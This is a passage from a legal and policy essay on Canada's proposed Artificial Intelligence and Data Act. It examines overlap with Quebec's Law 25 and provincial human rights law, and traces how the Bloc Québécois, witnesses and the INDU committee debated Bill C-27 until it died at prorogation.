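The fear that AIDA would override Law 25 therefore looks weak, but the complaint about duplication is stronger. Sookman wrote in June 2024 that the government "has not published anything" on how it would coordinate overlapping regulatory authority. He thought this was important because the initial list of high-impact systems mostly covered activities that the provinces already regulated.

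Clause 26 of the 2022 text comes closest to addressing how the Act would have worked alongside provincial laws. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken a provincial law, or was likely to, the minister could share relevant information with the regulator responsible. Under paragraph 26(1)(e), the eligible regulators included provincial bodies with functions like those of the federal privacy and human rights commissions. These would have included Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information and provincial human rights commissions, although Sookman wrote in 2023 that the human rights commissions were left out.

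The 2023 amendments would have made sharing easier. The AI and Data Commissioner would have taken over this power and needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the information might help a regulator enforce its own law. The amendments also added provincial financial regulators to the list. In its guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) described the Commissioner as a future "central hub on AI regulation" and said it had taken care to avoid duplicating existing requirements. But the existing laws it named, on privacy, human rights, and food and drugs, were federal.

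The new provisions for cooperation also listed only federal bodies. Section 26.1 would have let those bodies send information to the Commissioner, and section 33.1 would have let the Commissioner make arrangements to help them with their work. There may have been a good reason to leave provincial regulators out of section 26.1, since a province normally decides what its own regulators can disclose. That reason does not explain their omission from section 33.1, which concerned the powers of a federal official.

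Sookman was largely right. The Commissioner could have warned Quebec's regulator about the Montreal company, but the bill did not settle which of them would investigate first or whether either would accept an assessment prepared for the other.

Human rights law would have raised a similar problem. AIDA defined biased output using the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act, but most private employers are governed by provincial human rights laws. Quebec's human rights charter also prohibits discrimination based on language, political convictions and social condition, which are not on the federal list. The Montreal company could have tested its tool thoroughly for the biases AIDA covered and still sold employers a tool that discriminated on grounds Quebec prohibits.

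### What AIDA would have missed

Other critics thought AIDA covered too little. Scassa warns that it would have left important gaps, and that each province and territory would have needed its own framework to fill them. AIDA would not have applied to a system that a provincial ministry built to rank applicants for social housing, or to a Winnipeg company that sold tenant-screening software only in Manitoba. PIPEDA would still have protected the tenants' personal information, and they could have complained of discrimination afterwards, but AIDA would not have required the company to check the software for bias before selling it.

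Law 25 fills part of this gap in Quebec because it covers public bodies as well as businesses. But it is a privacy law, and the province's privacy statute for businesses imposes no general duty to test AI systems for discrimination.

Some of the gaps were unrelated to the provinces. Scassa points out that AIDA's exemption for the defence minister was broad enough to cover software for recruiting and managing staff.

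Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, call for accountability in both the public and private sectors and criticize AIDA for leaving out workers' rights. Their objection concerns the bill's priorities, not the division of powers. Parliament would have had difficulty providing much of what they wanted because labour law is mostly provincial, and adding broad rights for workers would have strengthened the constitutional case against AIDA. Parliament could have protected employees with less constitutional risk in workplaces it already regulates, such as banks and airlines.

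## What the Bloc Québécois and others said in Parliament, and how the bill died

The Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec and wants the province to become independent, defended Quebec's authority during the debates on Bill C-27, but mostly against the bill's privacy provisions. Its members were the most likely in Parliament to complain that AIDA invaded provincial jurisdiction, yet in those debates they did not argue that it exceeded the trade power, and a few praised it.

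### Second reading

At second reading, members debate a bill in principle and decide whether to send it to a committee. On 28 November 2022 the Speaker, Anthony Rota, ruled on how they would vote on this bill. The New Democratic Party (NDP) had asked him to separate AIDA from the privacy parts, under a rule for bills that combine measures that aren't closely related. The government objected that all three parts formed a single framework for protecting Canadians' privacy from the risks of AI.

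In his ruling, recorded in the House of Commons debates for that day, Rota accepted that privacy was a common theme. But AIDA's only cross-reference to the rest of the bill was a shared definition of personal information, so he ordered one vote on the two privacy parts and another on AIDA, without splitting the bill.

The ruling dealt with procedure and did not address the division of powers. The government's argument might still have weakened its case in court, because protecting privacy is less closely connected to trade than the purpose stated in clause 4.

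Cathay Wagantall, a Conservative, then raised objections that her party would repeat for two years. She said the minister alone would write AIDA's rules and impose fines, and that the government had started consulting only in June. She also opposed the tribunal in Part 2 of the bill as a bureaucratic middleman. It would have heard appeals of the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and decided on penalties. Luc Desilets of the Bloc replied that he found the AI part "very interesting". He said its aim was to regulate interprovincial and other trade and prohibit certain practices, and called it an important step forward.

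Sébastien Lemire, also of the Bloc, spoke later that day. His speech is in *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) on openparliament.ca, which republishes the parliamentary record. Lemire complained that AIDA did not define a high-impact system. If the term covered everything, he said, the Googles of this world might be the only companies that could risk using AI. He also summarized AIDA's plan for common requirements in interprovincial trade, without objecting to it.

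Lemire raised Quebec's authority separately. He had met Champagne in January 2022, before the bill existed, and pressed him to ensure the primacy of Quebec's privacy law. He now wanted to know when the federal act would apply, and whether the government had made the changes the Bloc had requested to Bill C-11, the privacy bill of the previous Parliament. He said his party was "satisfied with the answers we have received so far". Bill C-11 had no AI part, so the party was probably satisfied with answers about the new privacy act, which is little evidence of its view of AIDA.

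Two Liberal MPs offered reassurance, though both were talking about privacy. Majid Jowhari called the bill "a complement and a partner" to Quebec's privacy legislation (openparliament.ca, 2022), but that does not settle which law would prevail. Chandra Arya went further on 7 March 2023, telling the House that the bill "in no way would impede" Quebec's ability to act on its own law (openparliament.ca, 2023).

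On the same day, Caroline Desbiens gave the Bloc's clearest warning about Law 25. She called privacy a shared jurisdiction and said that Bill C-27 seemed consistent with Quebec's law but "offers no such guarantee" as drafted (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #165 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). She wanted the government to declare the Quebec law substantially similar by decree. That would have helped only with the privacy part of the bill, since AIDA had no exemption for substantially similar provincial laws.

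Desbiens called the AI part of the bill a good start, if a late one, and did not ask Ottawa to leave the matter to the provinces. She was troubled that Ontario had no up-to-date law on privacy and AI, so that the financial group Desjardins faced different rules there than in Quebec. She said the Bloc would vote for the bill but could still reject AIDA at third reading.

The House passed both motions on 24 April 2023. *2nd reading of Bill C-27* on openparliament.ca lists one result as 205 to 109, with the Bloc, the NDP and the Greens joining the Liberals, and the Conservatives opposed. The Bloc held 32 seats, so that motion would have passed even if every Bloc MP had voted against it.

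In June 2023, before committee hearings began, the Conservatives moved to have the committee split the bill into three. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Rick Perkins argued that AIDA had nothing to do with privacy. He called it a "total usurping of Parliament" because the minister would define what the law covered, decide whether someone had broken it and set the fine. Yves Perron of the Bloc thought the motion was a stunt to delay other business. He saw some merit in dividing the bill but said the committee should decide, and neither he nor Perkins mentioned the provinces.

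### What the committee heard

Champagne opened INDU's hearings on 26 September 2023 by promising amendments. One would recognize privacy as a fundamental right in the body of the new privacy act; the 2022 text mentioned it only in the preamble. Asked about this change, he said that "there were issues about jurisdiction" at the start, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He did not explain what the issues were or why they no longer worried him. Perhaps his lawyers feared that a statute declaring a right to privacy would look like a law about civil rights instead of trade. In any case, the remark shows that the division of powers had influenced the drafting of Bill C-27, though in the privacy act (Part 1) and not in AIDA.

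The most direct argument about AIDA came on 24 October, when Perkins asked David Fraser, a partner at McInnes Cooper, why the act might be open to a challenge under the Charter of Rights. Fraser answered about the division of powers instead. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he says that Parliament has "very little jurisdiction" over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto, or over a small company in Nova Scotia that decides to use an AI system. The chair then told Perkins that his time was up, and the committee moved on to international privacy standards.

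Fraser predicted significant gaps in what a federal law could reach, but he did not say that a court would strike AIDA down. His prediction is fair, but a company's size does not decide which government can regulate it. For example, a two-person firm that sells software across the country is engaged in interprovincial trade.

Lemire used his turn at that meeting to ask about Quebec's privacy law. Champagne had written to the committee that the law's provisions were essentially similar to the federal ones and could take precedence. Lemire asked Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at BLG, whether she agreed. She did, saying that Quebec's rules were stricter in places, such as on profiling and on sending data out of the province, and that she had no doubt they would pass the federal test. Neither discussed whether Champagne's assurance extended to AIDA.

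Sookman testified on 28 November (House of Commons, *INDU Committee Meeting*, 2023). He listed several criteria for a law on a technology like AI, including respect for "parliamentary sovereignty and the constitutional division of powers". He said AIDA either failed every one of them or had effects that nobody could know. But he did not develop the point about the division of powers in his opening remarks, and he made his full constitutional argument only in his paper the following June.

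His main charge was that Parliament would be handing its own job to the minister's department by leaving so much to regulations. He called this "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty". The committee did not yet have the text of the government's AIDA amendments when he spoke. Champagne's letter about them is dated the same day.

The remedies Sookman proposed were also federal. He admired a British private member's bill under which AI regulations would take effect only after both Houses of Parliament approved them. Such a rule would have restrained Canada's cabinet, but the approved regulations could still intrude on provincial jurisdiction. He wanted the labour minister to handle employment and the health department to handle health, and suggested leaving algorithmic discrimination to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. Those are sensible ways to use existing expertise, but the provinces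 regulate most employment and health care, so dividing the power among federal bodies would not have resolved a complaint from Quebec about jurisdiction.

Two days later the Conservatives tried again to separate AIDA from the rest of the bill. Ryan Williams told the House that he had asked seven witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, and that six had given it a one. Michelle Rempel Garner pointed out that AIDA was written before the release of ChatGPT, and compared debating it to debating rules for scribes after the arrival of the printing press. She quoted Sookman's warning about a "dangerous precedent" but left out his reference to the division of powers, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2023). She then moved to adjourn the debate, which she said would let members vote on splitting the bill. The House defeated her motion.

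### Quebec's regulator and Garon's question

Diane Poitras, president of Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information, testified on 12 December 2023 with the privacy commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia. She did not question Parliament's power to pass AIDA, though the hearing was an obvious occasion for Quebec's regulator to do so. Her evidence, in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2023), is about making two valid sets of rules work together.

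Lemire reminded her of the minister's assurance that Quebec's law would prevail in Quebec. She was more cautious, saying that some businesses already had to obey both laws and that this would continue. If the rules differed, she said, companies might be tempted to follow the less restrictive set. She wanted the federal bill to come closer to Quebec's law on anonymized information, penalties and privacy assessments before a company adopts a new technology.

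Poitras also said that Quebec had asked an advisory body, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, how to regulate AI, and that more than 200 experts had contributed. She thought voluntary principles had reached their limits and binding rules were now necessary. She seems to have expected a Quebec framework to exist beside a federal one, much as Pelletier had.

Her colleagues cited the relationship between the two levels of government mainly as a reason to oppose the tribunal. Michael McEvoy of British Columbia said that privacy commissioners needed to coordinate fines when a company broke the law in several provinces, and that they could not do so if a separate federal body imposed the federal share. Diane McLeod of Alberta worried about the effect on joint investigations. Both were discussing the privacy parts of the bill, and both objected that the federal and provincial systems would work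 badly together.

The Bloc came closest to a jurisdictional complaint about AIDA in early 2024, when its MP Jean-Denis Garon questioned Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights and former co-chief executive of BlackBerry's maker. Garon said that Ottawa was treating AI as a purely technological matter, "as if the federal government alone were responsible for regulating modernity". His concern was culture, which he feared AI would make more uniform. He asked what role Quebec and the other provinces should play, and whether Ottawa should consult and involve Quebec more.

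Balsillie replied that Quebec had the most to lose, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said that Law 25 set a higher standard than the federal bill, and that the bill did not make clear which law would prevail. He expected the federal law to prevail and companies to then move their business out of Quebec, as a polluter might cross a river for easier rules. He wanted the bill to spell out the provinces' role, but told Garon that Quebec's primary protection would be a federal bill at least as strong as Law 25.

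Balsillie overstated the danger of a federal override, and the comparison with the river is also doubtful. Poitras had told the committee that Quebec's law covers any business that collects or uses personal information in Quebec in the course of its activities, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office to Ottawa and keeping its Quebec customers. The company might still develop its products elsewhere. Garon took up the worry about a race to the bottom. He had asked for a larger role for Quebec but did not say that Parliament lacked the power to act.

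Brian Masse of the NDP also raised concerns about consultation at the same meeting. He read from a submission in which the Assembly of First Nations said the government had drafted the bill without the consultation with First Nations that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights requires. The committee agreed to ask the minister whom he had consulted.

### Stuck on clause 2

In April 2024 INDU began its clause-by-clause review, in which members vote on each clause and amendment. The chair had set aside April and May for it. Before members reached the first amendment, the Conservative Brad Vis moved that the committee hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Garon accused him of trying to delay the work, and the committee rejected the motion seven to four, as openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology* records. Vis said he had acted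 in good faith on an urgent warning from the Bank of Canada.

The first amendment added a "1" to the title of a schedule. It led to an argument because Perkins used it to question officials about the list of high-impact AI systems, some 20 pages later in the government's amendments, according to openparliament.ca. After the end of April, the committee was still on clause 2, which contained the entire new privacy act. Members were debating the seventh Conservative amendment, to which Garon had proposed a change, according to openparliament.ca. They never reached AIDA, so the Bloc never had to decide whether to move an amendment there to protect provincial law.

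On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ends the session and any government bills still before Parliament, so Bill C-27 died after more than 20 months in committee.

### How much jurisdiction mattered

The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, but only because it had been moving so slowly. Jurisdiction seems to have had little to do with the delay. No party announced that it would vote against AIDA because of the division of powers, the party most protective of Quebec supported the bill at second reading, and Fraser's answer lasted about a minute. Even with a perfect constitutional defence of AIDA, the committee would still have been stuck on the privacy act.

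AIDA's vagueness did more damage. Conservatives, the Bloc and witnesses with very different politics all complained that they could not tell what it would regulate. The government responded with a large set of amendments halfway through the hearings, which gave critics another reason to say it should have consulted before drafting. The dispute over the tribunal was separate, but it probably slowed AIDA too, because the privacy parts came first and the House had refused to separate them from AIDA. Delaying tactics also played a part, although the government itself had waited about five months to bring the bill up for debate.

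Provincial concerns did add some weight to these other complaints. Garon's question was partly about consultation, and the provincial commissioners disliked the tribunal partly because it would make cooperation harder. If the committee had reached the list of high-impact uses, which began with hiring, members from Quebec might well have raised the constitutional objection seriously.

The Bloc has kept defending Law 25 since then. In February 2026, Gabriel Ste-Marie asked Mélanie Joly, the new industry minister, how federal rules on sharing banking data would align with it (openparliament.ca). Garon moved an amendment stating that the federal rules would not displace provincial laws that require a consumer's consent (openparliament.ca). Banking is a federal matter, so his concern was that a valid federal law might override Quebec's. AI regulation was back before INDU by June 2026, when Sookman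 (2026) published his new testimony to the committee as *AI Regulation in Canada*.
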